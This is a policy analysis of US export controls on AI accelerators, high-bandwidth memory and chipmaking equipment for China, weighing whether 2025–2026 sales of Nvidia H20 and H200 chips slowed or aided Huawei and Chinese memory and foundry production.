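If each stack contained eight memory dies, 7 million dies would make 875,000 stacks, enough for only about 77,000 working chips at the same yield. The 7 million figure is evidently the number of stacks, not dies.

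Even with the unit corrected, 7 million stacks looks high. In September 2025, Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026. Epoch AI's later estimate, that Chinese-made HBM would support about 240,000 Huawei chips, is much closer to that figure. Grunewald and Akula also expected most of the output to be HBM3, the fourth generation of the technology. But they also say that in February 2026 CXMT was still manufacturing the second generation, comparable to memory South Korean firms first made in 2016, and was trying to skip the third. To reach 7 million stacks, CXMT and its Chinese rivals would have had to take a new product from development to mass production within the year. Grunewald and Akula call their estimates highly uncertain.

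CXMT has enough factory space. Patel and colleagues put its capacity at a little over 250,000 wafers a month in September 2025, and calculated that China could make tens of millions of HBM stacks with less than half of its wafers. But CXMT had not yet installed the tooling to turn ordinary DRAM lines into HBM lines. The price of ordinary DRAM also rose by an estimated 50% in the last quarter of 2025, so each wafer CXMT moves to HBM costs it sales in a very profitable market. CXMT may soon have more money to build with. SemiAnalysis, Patel's semiconductor research firm, reported in 2026 that the company was about to list its shares on Shanghai's STAR Market.

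The December 2024 rule also tried to slow this production by changing the definition of an advanced memory factory. The 2022 definition relied on half-pitch, a measure of how finely a plant draws its circuits. BIS recognised that this definition missed HBM, because a plant could pack in far more memory by stacking dies, without drawing finer circuits. The new definition covers DRAM with a memory cell smaller than 0.0019 square micrometres, or with more than 0.288 gigabits of memory per square millimetre of footprint. Under the second criterion, a stack of eight dies has eight times the density of a single die.

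The controls on the machines themselves have gaps. To make a stack, a factory has to form vertical connections through each die, then align and bond the dies. According to Patel and colleagues, CXMT could still buy leading equipment for the vertical connections from Japanese suppliers. The controls do restrict the newest bonding machines, but older ones do the same job more slowly at little extra cost. Chinese packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu were building capacity for the later steps, so a measure aimed at CXMT alone would miss part of the work. Grunewald and Akula add that the rules leave out hybrid bonding, which makes stacks thinner by joining dies directly, without solder bumps. Manufacturers will probably need it for future generations.

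Huawei announced in September 2025 that its next accelerators would use HBM of its own design. It did not make clear who would manufacture the memory. Grunewald and Akula thought CXMT was the most likely manufacturer and Huawei and its partners the alternative. If CXMT makes it, "Huawei's HBM" and "CXMT's HBM" may largely be the same wafers, and a forecast that adds them together could count those wafers twice. When Grunewald and Akula wrote, Huawei still relied mainly on its stockpile of Samsung HBM, plus a smaller amount from SK Hynix.

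### Memory shipped to be removed

In late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies reportedly used the export rules' treatment of packaged memory to send Samsung HBM to China. According to SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, Samsung's distributor for the region supplied the memory to a chip-design company, which had another firm package it with a cheap logic die made with an old process. Patel and colleagues later described the resulting chips as non-functional. They looked like finished processors with computing power far below the export limits, but the memory was only loosely attached, so a buyer in China could remove and use it.

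These packages probably did not qualify for the exemption, because processing can hardly be the dominant function of a chip whose processor does nothing. On that reading, the scheme broke the rule, and BIS could have acted against it without amending the rule. SemiAnalysis interpreted the law more permissively, saying that companies could still ship chips with HBM as long as the chips stayed below the computing limits. Grunewald and Akula want BIS to investigate whether the suppliers knowingly violated the controls, and to warn manufacturers about orders for memory in packages that are easy to take apart.

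Patel and colleagues believe the trade has stopped. They disclosed it privately in January 2025 and publicly some time later, and then saw the revenues of the companies involved return to normal. Grunewald and Akula cite the same judgement, so they don't provide a second assessment. Revenue is reasonable evidence that a large trade through particular firms has ended, but it is weak evidence about whether a new trade has started through other firms. Patel and colleagues warned that HBM might still be reaching China by other routes, and Heim said in August 2025 that China was smuggling it.

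### Could Huawei use the memory in an H200?

Despite this episode, the H200 is not a practical source of HBM for Huawei, for engineering reasons and, even more clearly, because of cost. In an H200, thousands of tiny solder joints connect each stack to the interposer, and hardened resin fills the space around them. A salvager would have to free the stacks without cracking dies thinner than a sheet of paper. The recovered memory would be HBM3E, which has a different layout of channels and contacts from the HBM2E in Huawei's stockpile, so a processor built for HBM2E could not simply use it.

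A 910C needs eight memory stacks and an H200 contains six, so even with perfect recovery Huawei would have to destroy four H200s to build three 910Cs, which are inferior accelerators. The memory alone is also worth too little to justify destroying the chip. Samsung's 7 million stacks from December 2024 were worth a little over $1 billion, or about $150 each. Newer stacks cost more, but even at ten times that price, six of them would fetch $9,000, compared with $27,000 for the intact H200.

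CXMT's engineers could learn something by cutting open an HBM3E stack, but they would need only a few samples. Licensing hundreds of thousands of chips makes little difference to whether they can get those samples.

The claim that Huawei gains no memory from the H200 is correct if it refers to memory as a component. In the model of Chinese supply set out earlier, H200 sales add to imported chips but don't change the number of HBM stacks available to domestic factories, so Huawei's shortage of parts stays the same.

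### The user and the chipmaker

Whether the memory control has lost its purpose depends on whom BIS meant to keep the memory from, and the 2024 rule supports two answers. One is Chinese chipmakers, because BIS wanted to slow China's production of its own accelerators. The other is Chinese users, because BIS also justified the control on the grounds that advanced AI models need memory capacity and bandwidth, and that such models could aid military and intelligence work, cyberattacks and mass surveillance.

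For the user, buying an H200 gets round the control on HBM. CSIS observed in December 2024 that anyone who buys an AI chip is by default also buying HBM, and a company such as Tencent has no reason to care whether its bandwidth comes in an Nvidia package or a Huawei one. Grunewald and Akula likewise argue that the H200 gives Chinese companies better performance without any need to import HBM stacks for domestic chips. How much this weakens the control depends on how many H200s are delivered. At the autumn 2026 level, one quarter's H200s provided roughly half the bandwidth that Patel and colleagues expected from Huawei's entire 2026 output of 910Cs. That addition was substantial, but it ended when the shipments stopped.

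The HBM control still constrains Chinese chipmakers. Beijing's request for relief on HBM in the 2025 trade talks is consistent with this, because the H20 was already coming back on sale. Beijing would have had less reason to ask if the memory inside Nvidia's chips had met its needs.

Heim argues against selling HBM because it would improve Huawei's own accelerators. That argument also applies to other countries, where those chips would compete with American ones. Washington can refuse licences to Chinese companies that want American chips for use in third countries, but once Huawei had Korean memory, Washington could not impose a similar condition on the Ascend chips built with it.

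## Does selling American chips hold back Chinese ones?

H200 sales might take customers from Huawei without supplying it with memory. Defenders of the sales say this would strengthen the controls on memory and chipmaking equipment. They argue that if Chinese companies can buy from Nvidia, Huawei will earn less and improve more slowly, and China will need foreign memory and chipmaking machines for longer.

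### The case for keeping China dependent

When Washington lifted the H20 ban in July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said he wanted Chinese developers "addicted" to American AI technology, according to Rhodium Group. David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, defended the decision on similar grounds. Jensen Huang, who ran Nvidia until November 2026 and had an obvious commercial interest, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

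Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that the harder it is for China to get American chips, the more it will invest in its own. Huawei sells phones and other devices across Latin America, the Middle East and Africa, and if its AI chips come close to matching American ones, customers there will have a reason to buy everything from Huawei. The paper therefore recommends selling China capable chips, though not the best ones.

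ITIF's *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, from spring 2025, reaches the same conclusion about chips but supports keeping the equipment controls, because it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". ITIF also argues that American firms need foreign revenue to pay for their next products, but Nvidia, at least, has not needed China for this. It reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter to 25 October 2026, up 110% in a year, and licensed sales to China made up about 2% of that revenue.

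Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Chinese companies prefer Nvidia's chips and will buy them if they can.
2. These purchases cost Huawei revenue and software developers.
3. With less of both, Chinese chipmaking advances more slowly.
4. The bans on memory and equipment therefore stay effective for longer.

The last step follows fairly easily from the others, as long as Washington keeps the bans in place. (Toolmakers use the same reasoning to ask for looser equipment controls, but loosening them would remove the benefit.) The first three steps are claims about how Chinese buyers, chipmakers and officials behave, and the evidence for them varies widely.

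### Do Chinese companies want Nvidia's chips?

Selling American chips does hold back Chinese ones, largely because of software. Developers program Nvidia's processors through CUDA, a mature set of tools that Rhodium Group considers far easier to use and maintain than CANN, Huawei's equivalent. A company racing to release models has little desire to spend months moving its code to a less reliable system.

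Prices support the same conclusion. By the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (roughly $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). At Nvidia's reported asking price of $27,000 each, the eight chips would cost $216,000. The server's other components and higher memory prices account for some of the difference, but buyers were evidently paying a large premium. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are less powerful and comply with the export rules. At list price, those orders came to over $35 billion, nearly fifteen times Nvidia's licensed H200-family sales in the quarter to October.

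Chinese companies can want Nvidia's chips without depending on them. The H20 ban lasted only three months, but it gave them a reason to pay to keep a second supplier. Rhodium Group expected them to use the H20 for their immediate computing needs while continuing to invest in Huawei's system as insurance against another ban.

Huawei was meanwhile developing software to run CUDA programs on its Ascend chips. It had taken a similar approach with its phone operating system, HarmonyOS, which at first ran Android apps. This gave developers time to write native apps, and in 2024 Huawei released a version without Android compatibility. Translating CUDA is technically harder, but HarmonyOS shows how a company can use compatibility with a foreign product to prepare to replace it.

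### Does a sale for Nvidia cost Huawei one?

Only if Huawei has chips left to sell. If it sells everything it can make, an imported H200 goes to a buyer whom Huawei could not have supplied anyway. The earlier model of Chinese supply left this effect out, and one line is enough to add it:

Huawei's sales = the smaller of (chips it can make) and (total demand − imported chips)

This assumes that buyers take the imported chips first. This example reuses the invented figures from the earlier one, with Huawei standing in for all Chinese producers. Chinese producers can make 350,000 chips while the memory control is in force, and Chinese companies can use 900,000 in total.

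| Imported chips | Demand left for Huawei | Huawei's sales | Total chips in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| 500,000 | 400,000 | 350,000 | 850,000 |
| 550,000 | 350,000 | 350,000 | 900,000 |
| 700,000 | 200,000 | 200,000 | 900,000 |
| 900,000 | 0 | 0 | 900,000 |

The first 550,000 imported chips take no sales from Huawei, and every one of them adds to China's computing power. Each further import takes a sale from Huawei, but by then Chinese companies have all the chips they can use. In this model, the United States can take customers from Huawei only after giving up on limiting how much computing power China has. That may be acceptable to someone who cares mainly about the future of Chinese chipmaking, but not to someone who wants to keep Chinese AI developers short of computing power.

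China looked much more like the upper rows of the table in 2025 and 2026. Huawei was short of memory, and Rhodium Group counts Huawei's inability to meet Chinese demand among the most prominent arguments against the H20 decision. The tripled price of H200 servers also fits, but it is indirect evidence. It shows a shortage of Nvidia's chips and doesn't establish how easily Huawei sells its own.

Nvidia gave investors a different impression in November 2025, when it attributed the lack of large H20 orders to geopolitics and "an increasingly competitive China market", according to VectorShift's summary of its earnings call. If Nvidia was right about the competition, some buyers already had an acceptable alternative to the H20. That would be less surprising than buyers having an alternative to the H200, because Nvidia had cut the H20's computing power.

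Imports could also hurt Huawei even while it sells every chip it makes. Huawei can charge more in a shortage, so a partial supply of H200s might lower its prices. Competition over software also depends on where programmers spend their time. An engineer with access to an H200 has less reason to learn Huawei's CANN software and report its faults, however many Ascend chips Huawei has sold to others. This part of Lutnick's argument holds even in a shortage, but it only justifies selling enough American chips to keep the best developers on CUDA, not hundreds of thousands.

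### Would fewer sales slow Chinese chipmaking?

TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 in Taiwan in 2019. After American restrictions, Huawei moved production to mainland China, and by 2022 it had a slightly better chip, the 910B. ITIF cites this as a sign that controls speed up Chinese chipmaking.

But Huawei made the move because restrictions on foundry access had cut it off from its manufacturer. Chinese companies could still buy Nvidia's best chips at the time, so the case is weak evidence of what happens when Washington bans those chips or allows them again. Huawei's later chip production was also less of a domestic success than it seemed. Rhodium Group describes how Huawei obtained Ascend logic dies from TSMC through two obscure Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir. Estimates of Huawei's output for 2025 ranged from 200,000 accelerators, in internal American government assessments, to 700,000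 or more once analysts counted the dies from TSMC.

Lost revenue also matters less to an industry with government backing. ITIF itself lists three national investment funds that Beijing created for semiconductors, worth 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first two predate the chip ban by eight and three years, so Beijing had decided to build this industry well before Washington restricted AI chips. The 2019 fund was 47% larger than the first, and the 2024 fund was 69% larger than the second. This faster growth is consistent with the claim that the ban made Beijing invest more, but two intervals are weak evidence, and other controls tightened over the same years.

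Brookings acknowledges that Huawei was already investing in AI chips and claims only that a shortage of American chips will make it invest more. That is plausible, but neither Brookings nor ITIF estimates how much more. The case for the sales depends on the size of that increase, because China is certain to gain computing power from each imported chip.

Chinese factories also have customers outside AI. SMIC's 7-nanometre process, which it uses for Ascend dies, came to public attention in 2023 through the processor in a Huawei phone. Phone chips give SMIC income and practice on the same machines, regardless of what Nvidia sells to data centres. But phones do not use HBM, almost all of which goes into AI accelerators. If imports reduced demand for Ascend chips, the damage would be greatest in memory, where China is weakest. For now, though, Huawei wants far more HBM than Chinese producers can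 make, so a modest fall in its orders would not reduce their output.

### A limit that moves with Chinese chips

The dependence argument also affects where officials set the performance limit for exported chips. Rhodium Group distinguishes two policies. The Biden administration followed a freeze-in-place strategy, which keeps this limit fixed so that China falls further behind as American chips improve. On a sliding scale, the limit rises as Chinese chips improve, so American companies can always offer something competitive.

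The case for a sliding scale rests on foreign availability, an old principle of export control that says a country gains little by refusing to sell what the buyer can get elsewhere. If the limit is frozen, Huawei will eventually make a better chip than the best one Nvidia may export. Nvidia's permitted chip will then attract few buyers, and Huawei will have the Chinese market to itself. Officials following freeze-in-place accept that outcome because they care more about how far China's best chips lag behind America's than about who sells them.

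Moolenaar, the House committee chairman, proposed a stricter kind of sliding scale in July 2025. He had supported the H20 ban and objected to lifting it. In a letter described in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China*, he asked Lutnick to set the limit just above the most powerful chip China can produce at scale. American companies could then compete with Huawei, while Chinese developers would gain little they could not get at home.

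Moolenaar thought the H20 was well above that level, especially in its memory. The administration also judged the chip against what Huawei could offer, and decided to allow its sale. They could disagree because the comparison comes out differently for computing power and memory bandwidth. Epoch AI's estimates imply that the average accelerator Huawei makes in 2026 has about 59% of the computing power of an H100, which is four times that of an H20. Yet the H20 has 25% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's Ascend 910C. An export limit tied to the computing power of Chinese chips would easily allow the H20, while one tied to their memory bandwidth might well have excluded it in 2025.

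The H200 is a clearer case, because its lead is hard to describe as "just above." It has the same computing power as the H100, about 1.7 times that of Huawei's average chip, and one and a half times the 910C's bandwidth.

The words "at scale" are also hard to apply. In his letter, Moolenaar put SMIC's output for 2025 at 200,000 Ascend 910Bs, compared with more than 14 million AI processors that American companies planned to deploy. Given that gap, Nvidia could multiply China's computing power by selling enough chips that only matched Huawei's, unless the rule also capped the quantity. Tom's Hardware objected that the Chinese military does not need mass-produced chips. It could use better processors that China makes in small numbers, which a limit based on mass production would ignore.

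### The feedback loop

Under a sliding scale, a gap in the memory or equipment controls can also raise the limit on chip exports. Suppose, with invented figures, that China's best mass-produced chip has a TPP of 10,000 and the United States allows exports up to 10% above that, or 11,000. If such a gap then lets Huawei improve its chip to 14,000, the export limit rises to 15,400, and China gains access to better American chips as well as a better one of its own. Under a frozen limit, it would gain only the better domestic chip.

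Weak controls on memory and machines can also loosen the limit on finished chips, which is the reverse of the effect that critics of the chip sales describe. Huawei's recent accelerators show how this could happen. Many of them contain Samsung memory bought before the December 2024 deadline or logic dies that TSMC made for a front company. An official who took those chips as proof of what China can make would raise the limit on Nvidia's exports because earlier controls had let foreign parts through. To prevent this, BIS would have to estimate what Huawei could build from Chinese parts alone, and analysts have found even its total output hard to estimate.

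Rhodium Group adds that if Washington relaxes its limits whenever Chinese chips improve, Beijing has a further reason to fund the improvement, because it then gets access to better foreign chips as well as better domestic ones. Chinese companies have the same incentive to support Huawei even while they buy from Nvidia.

Supporters of the sales would answer that better imported chips take customers from Huawei and slow its next improvement. Whether the loop speeds up or dies down therefore depends on whether Beijing's extra support for Huawei outweighs the business Huawei loses to Nvidia, which is very little during a shortage.

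The evidence so far is not enough to establish that the loop has operated. Washington went from allowing sales of the H20 to allowing sales of the H200 in less than five months, and Rhodium Group had predicted in July 2025 that a government using a sliding scale would move in this direction. But the American and Chinese governments were negotiating over trade throughout that time, and a deal would explain the change even if Huawei's progress played no part. The H200 is also more powerful than a chip chosen to closely match Chinese ones would need to be.

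### Beijing chooses how many to let in

Lutnick's plan depends on Beijing letting Chinese companies buy the chips they want. Rhodium Group questioned this assumption in July 2025, noting that Chinese officials could favour "autonomous and controllable" technology in important supply chains, restrict foreign products through cybersecurity reviews, or apply environmental standards. China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, had already introduced energy-efficiency rules in 2024 that barred new H20 installations on paper, although officials had not necessarily enforced them.

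Within weeks, at the end of July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20, and officials then discouraged companies from buying it. Nvidia sold only about $50 million worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in October 2025, according to VectorShift's summary, out of $57 billion in total revenue.

The H200 faced a more formal barrier, because the planning agency had to approve every purchase. It approved almost none in the first half of 2026. Huang told investors that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. In July, the technology publication The Information reported that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek and others that they could apply to buy limited numbers of H200s for training models. The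 total might be under 200,000, and Beijing wanted companies to prefer Chinese processors for inference (running finished models).

The first sizeable deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 H200s each. Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that Beijing wanted the companies to keep the rest of the chips the US had licensed them to buy outside the mainland, so that domestic chipmakers could grow. By early November, several large internet companies had about 10,000 H200s each, and small numbers had also come in through intermediaries.

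Two people told Reuters that about 600,000 more were waiting in Hong Kong. At $27,000 each, they would be worth about $16 billion, almost seven times what Nvidia sold under licence in the quarter to 25 October, so most were probably unsold stock. The Financial Times had reported in August that Nvidia was holding around 500,000 H200s, built largely for Chinese customers.

Dividing the market this way lets Beijing get much of the benefit of American chips with little harm to Huawei. Chinese developers use the H200 for training, where Chinese chips are weakest, and Huawei keeps the demand for inference. In the invented example above, Beijing does best with 550,000 imports, enough to satisfy every buyer while Huawei still sells everything it makes. Washington can set a maximum, but Beijing chooses the quantity below it and has no reason to choose one that harms its own chipmakers. The real quota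 was tighter than the example suggests. It left Chinese companies short of computing power, presumably because Beijing wanted them to put up with Chinese chips and learn to use them.

The import block lends some support to one part of Lutnick's case. Beijing kept foreign chips out while its own companies were asking for them, evidently because officials believe that large imports would hurt Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. Those officials know the industry better than outside analysts do. But because they also block the imports, the chips can't do the harm that Lutnick hoped for.

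### After the halt

Nvidia announced on 17 November 2026 that it was no longer shipping the chips, but did not explain why. *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reports that the company's forecast for the next quarter includes no data-centre revenue from China. Beijing's import policy is one possible cause, since Nvidia had little reason to add to a stockpile of chips in Hong Kong. Other possible causes are the resignation the week before of Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, and the new export rules Washington had issued the previous day. Nvidia also announced a board committee on national security and export controls, whose new chair, Harvey Jones, said that "national security dynamics are making major changes in our marketplace" (Deccan Chronicle, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Chinese companies were still paying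 several times the official price, so weak demand among them does not explain the halt. Whatever the cause, the halt gives those companies another reason to keep a Chinese supplier.

Huang's figure of zero was out of date by the autumn, but not by much. A rough share for 2026 can be worked out by comparing Nvidia's licensed sales with Huawei's production. The $2.4 billion corresponds to about 89,000 H200s, and Epoch AI expects Huawei's output for the year to equal 880,000 H100s. Since an H200 and an H100 have the same computing power, Nvidia's share of the two companies' total is

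89,000 ÷ (89,000 + 880,000) ≈ 9%

The share would be 6% at $40,000 a chip and 12% at $20,000. The calculation shows that Huawei had little licensed competition from Nvidia's data-centre chips. It doesn't measure the whole market, because it leaves out AMD, Huawei's Chinese rivals, smuggled chips, Nvidia's weaker graphics cards and the computing power that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Too few H200s arrived in China to take many customers from Huawei, so 2026 is a poor test of whether large sales would slow Chinese chipmaking. Critics cannot cite good new Huawei chips as evidence that selling the H200 failed to hold the company back. Nor can Lutnick credit the sales if the chips are bad, since the memory shortage is a likelier reason. A better test may come from the 3 million RTX Pro 5500s that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered. They are weaker than the H200, but the order is large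 enough to compete with Huawei for inference work, which Beijing has tried to reserve for Chinese chips.

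## Logic dies: equipment bans and access to foreign foundries

Memory supply limited Huawei's production in 2026, but an accelerator also needs logic dies, and American controls make those hard to get as well. A Chinese designer can order them from a Chinese foundry such as SMIC, which depends on imported machines, or from a foreign one, which for advanced chips usually means TSMC. The January 2026 rule on the H200 did not change the controls on either route, so H200 sales can affect them only through politics, lobbying or competition for factory space.

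### The controls on machines

Washington built up the equipment controls in stages, as McGuire (2025) explains in *Protecting the Foundation*, congressional testimony by a former official who helped develop them. The first Trump administration dealt with companies one at a time. It put the memory maker Fujian Jinhua on the Entity List in 2018 and SMIC in 2020, and in 2019 it persuaded the Dutch government to keep ASML's EUV machines out of China.

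The Biden administration's rules of 2022 to 2024 covered whole categories of machines and factories. The administration also put 16 advanced plants on the Entity List, and its limits on American engineers led US companies to stop visiting such plants and supporting them remotely. Most Chinese toolmakers are on the Entity List too, which cuts them off from American components they could otherwise use to build rival machines.

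Dutch and Japanese rules are narrower than American ones, and China used the difference to buy more of the immersion deep ultraviolet lithography machines that SMIC needs for multipatterning. It bought 90 from ASML in 2024, or 70% of the company's worldwide total, compared with 15 to 20 a year in 2021 and 2022.

McGuire calls the equipment controls the foundation of all the others, because the United States can decide which advanced chips China gets only as long as China cannot make them itself. If Chinese factories could fill any gap, refusing Nvidia a licence would change whose chips Chinese companies use but not how many they have. Restricting chipmaking machines is a good way to prevent this, because they account for 70% to 80% of the capital cost of an advanced factory, and five American, Dutch and Japanese companies hold 80% to 85% of the market for them.

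Limits on chip sales depend on the equipment controls, but not the other way round. Tencent's use of H200s does not help SMIC make wafers, whereas giving SMIC EUV machines would, after some years, make it pointless to limit what Nvidia sells. The equipment controls also make it effective for Washington to stop chip sales. When Nvidia stopped shipping H200s in November 2026, its Chinese customers had no domestic chip of the same quality.

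### How far Chinese toolmakers have come

In 2023 Chinese toolmakers supplied 3.2% of the world's chipmaking equipment by value and 9.6% of what factories in China bought, according to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*. The research firm Bernstein put their share of the Chinese market at 15%. The China Semiconductor Industry Association reports a domestic share of 25% in 2024 and 35% in 2025, when the target was 30% (TrendForce, *China's Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%*, 2026).

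These figures probably don't belong in one series. A rise from 15% or less to 25% within a year would be extraordinary, so the association may well count differently. The association's own figure rose ten points in 2025, which is already fast, and government mandates may explain part of that rise. *China's chip industry uses 35 percent domestically sourced equipment* (Van Gerven, 2026) mentions reports that Beijing now requires chipmakers to buy at least half of their new production equipment from Chinese suppliers.

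The average also overstates China's progress on the hardest machines. CSET found that between 2019 and 2024 Chinese firms raised their share of the deposition market from 2% to 7% and gained eight percentage points in dry etching, while ASML and Nikon kept control of lithography. A wafer has to pass through every kind of machine, so a factory that buys 35% of its equipment at home still cannot make any chips without imports if no Chinese lithography machine is good enough for the job. McGuire estimates that a plant with only Chinese equipment could probably make chips no more advanced than the 90-nanometre generation, which first went on sale in 2004.

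### How many logic dies can China make?

Estimates of China's advanced chip output differ by more than a factor of two. Patel and colleagues put SMIC's capacity for 7-nanometre and better chips at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025, and called that conservative. Reuters' *Top Chinese chipmakers plan to boost advanced chip output, Nikkei reports* (2026) gives fewer than 20,000 for the whole country in February 2026. UBS estimates no more than 50,000, even though it counts a much wider class of chips, according to Tom's Hardware.

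| Source | What it counts | Wafers a month |
|---|---|---|
| Patel and colleagues | SMIC, 7 nanometres and better, end of 2025 | 45,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | the same, 2026 | 60,000 |
| Patel and colleagues | the same, 2027 | 80,000 |
| Nikkei, via Reuters | China, advanced chips, early 2026 | under 20,000 |
| Nikkei, via Reuters | China's goal for one to two years later | 100,000 |
| UBS, via Tom's Hardware | China, 28 nanometres and better | 30,000 to 50,000 |

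The UBS figure is much closer to Nikkei's than to Patel's. Some of the gap may arise because one source counts installed capacity and another counts finished wafers. New plants will make the total harder to track. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei is adding two dedicated factories whose ownership is unclear, and China's second-largest foundry, Hua Hong, expects to make several thousand 7-nanometre wafers a month by the end of 2026 (heise online, *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*).

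How many accelerators a given number of wafers can support depends heavily on yield. If defects fall on a wafer at random, the share of good dies is

good dies = e^(−D × A)

where D is the number of defects per square millimetre and A is the area of the die. Epoch AI illustrates the effect with a Huawei phone processor of 137 square millimetres and an assumed yield of 70%, which implies a D of about 0.0026. At that defect rate, the 665-square-millimetre dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C would have a yield of only 18%. The new Ascend 950 uses two dies of about 400 square millimetres, with a yield of 35%. Epoch AI thinks that Huawei shrank the dies for this reason. The Council on Foreign Relations had noticed from Huawei's roadmap that its 2026 chip would be less powerful than its predecessor, and suggested that Chinese factories were struggling.

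These numbers allow a rough check on whether logic dies limit Huawei. Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 includes 1.07 million chips of the 950 series. With two dies each, and a fifth of the packages failing in assembly, they need about 2.7 million good dies. A standard wafer holds around 140 dies of this size, of which about 50 would work:

2.7 million ÷ 50 ÷ 12 ≈ 4,500 wafers a month

Even Nikkei's low figure is enough for that. The remaining 430,000 chips in Epoch AI's estimate are 910Cs, which need the larger dies. Making all of those at SMIC, at the same defect rate, would take roughly another 6,400 wafers a month. Memory would still run out before logic dies, consistent with Patel and colleagues' forecast that SMIC would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025.

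But that conclusion depends on the yield. If only 10% of the 950's dies worked, Huawei would need some 16,000 wafers a month for that series alone. That is most of China's advanced output by Nikkei's count, and SMIC also has to make phone processors. TechInsights is similarly pessimistic in *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026). Its engineers took apart a Huawei phone chip and confirmed that SMIC's newest process, N+3, works for chips of that size, but they expect yields on data-centre chips to be too low for the process to be viable. Epoch AI believes that SMIC makes the 950 on N+3.

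Huawei's plans have grown. In September 2025 it aimed to make up to 1.6 million dies in 2026, including enough for 600,000 910Cs, according to a Bloomberg report cited in RCR Wireless's *Huawei to double output of Ascend AI chips*. Epoch AI's later estimate of 1.5 million finished accelerators implies about 3 million dies. At its September 2026 conference, Huawei brought forward the training version of its next chip by three quarters but admitted that supply could not keep up with demand, as Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*.

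### Do chip sales weaken the equipment ban?

If Nvidia may sell China its second-best processor, ASML or Applied Materials could ask to sell their second-best machines. They would have a lot to gain. According to McGuire's figures, in 2024 the three largest American toolmakers sold over $20 billion of equipment in China, ASML over $11.5 billion and Tokyo Electron over $5.5 billion. Most of that trade was lawful, and it was far larger than the $2.4 billion that Nvidia earned from licensed H200s in the quarter to October 2026. Rhodium Group predicted in July 2025 that toolmakers might use the H20 decision to press an older complaint that the bans only speed up Chinese rivals such as Naura and AMEC.

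ASML repeated the complaint in 2026 in a different dispute, over the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress to make allied equipment rules as strict as American ones. The bill could block sales of ASML's immersion machines to China, along with spare parts and servicing for those already there. ASML called this a bad idea that would accelerate Chinese toolmaking, according to a report in the Chinese technology outlet 快科技, *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026). The company was opposing a new restriction, and its argument, as reported, did not rely on Nvidia's licences.

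In late 2024, CSIS tested the complaint that export controls pushed China to build its own chipmaking equipment against the industry's history, and found it too simple. Beijing set targets for replacing foreign machines in 2015, including a Chinese EUV machine before 2030, and Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, a year before the broad controls. Research spending at eight listed Chinese toolmakers grew very quickly both before and after the controls, though somewhat more slowly after 2021. China also came to dominate the equipment for making solar cells, which Washington never restricted.

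CSIS accepts that the controls increased China's desire for its own machines. The memory maker YMTC assigned more than 800 people to remove American technology from its supply chain in 2019, before any significant control applied to it. But a company also needs parts and expertise, and the later controls made both harder to get.

The reported jump to 35% in 2025 came after that study and supports ASML's case, but it may overstate the change. Chinese chipmakers had stockpiled foreign machines in anticipation of new bans, and a fall in imports raises the domestic share by itself. In a hypothetical case where Chinese suppliers' sales stay at $10 billion while imports fall from $30 billion to $20 billion, the domestic share rises from 25% to 33%. A fall in imports cannot be the whole explanation, because Chinese toolmakers posted record revenues for 2025, as Tom's Hardware reports. ASML's argument,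 if correct, does not depend on Nvidia having sold H200s.

Nvidia competes with Huawei, so its interest is the opposite of the toolmakers'. Rhodium Group suspected that the administration would keep the equipment controls intact, and it mostly did. Within weeks of allowing the H20, BIS withdrew the standing waivers that let Samsung and SK Hynix bring American equipment into their Chinese plants, and TSMC lost its waiver too, according to Fortune (2025). BIS said it was closing loopholes that put American companies "at a competitive disadvantage". The demand for equal treatment led officials to take a privilege away from foreign firms instead of extending it to American ones.

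In February 2026, a month after the H200 rule, BIS announced one of its largest penalties. Applied Materials and its Korean subsidiary agreed to pay $252.5 million over allegations that they had sent controlled equipment to a restricted Chinese buyer (Arnold & Porter, *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement with Applied Materials over Alleged Unauthorized Reexports*, 2026).

Both steps count against the idea that the H20 decision quickly softened all the other controls, but neither shows that chip sales made the equipment controls stricter. Rhodium Group had listed the withdrawal of the waivers among measures BIS had drafted before the H20 decision, and a settlement reflects past conduct more than current policy.

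Suspending the Affiliates Rule loosened the equipment controls, although the trade talks are a better explanation for the suspension than the chip sales are. McGuire lists factories with ties to SMIC and Huawei that are not on the Entity List, some across the street from plants that are. The suspension made it easier for any of these factories that are majority-owned by listed companies to buy machines.

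### How TSMC's dies reached Huawei

Huawei could not order from TSMC after 2020, so it went through Sophgo, another Chinese chip designer. Sophgo submitted Huawei's design to TSMC as its own order, according to Reuters sources cited by TechSpot. TSMC apparently did not know the chip was Huawei's. The die later turned up in Huawei's Ascend 910B.

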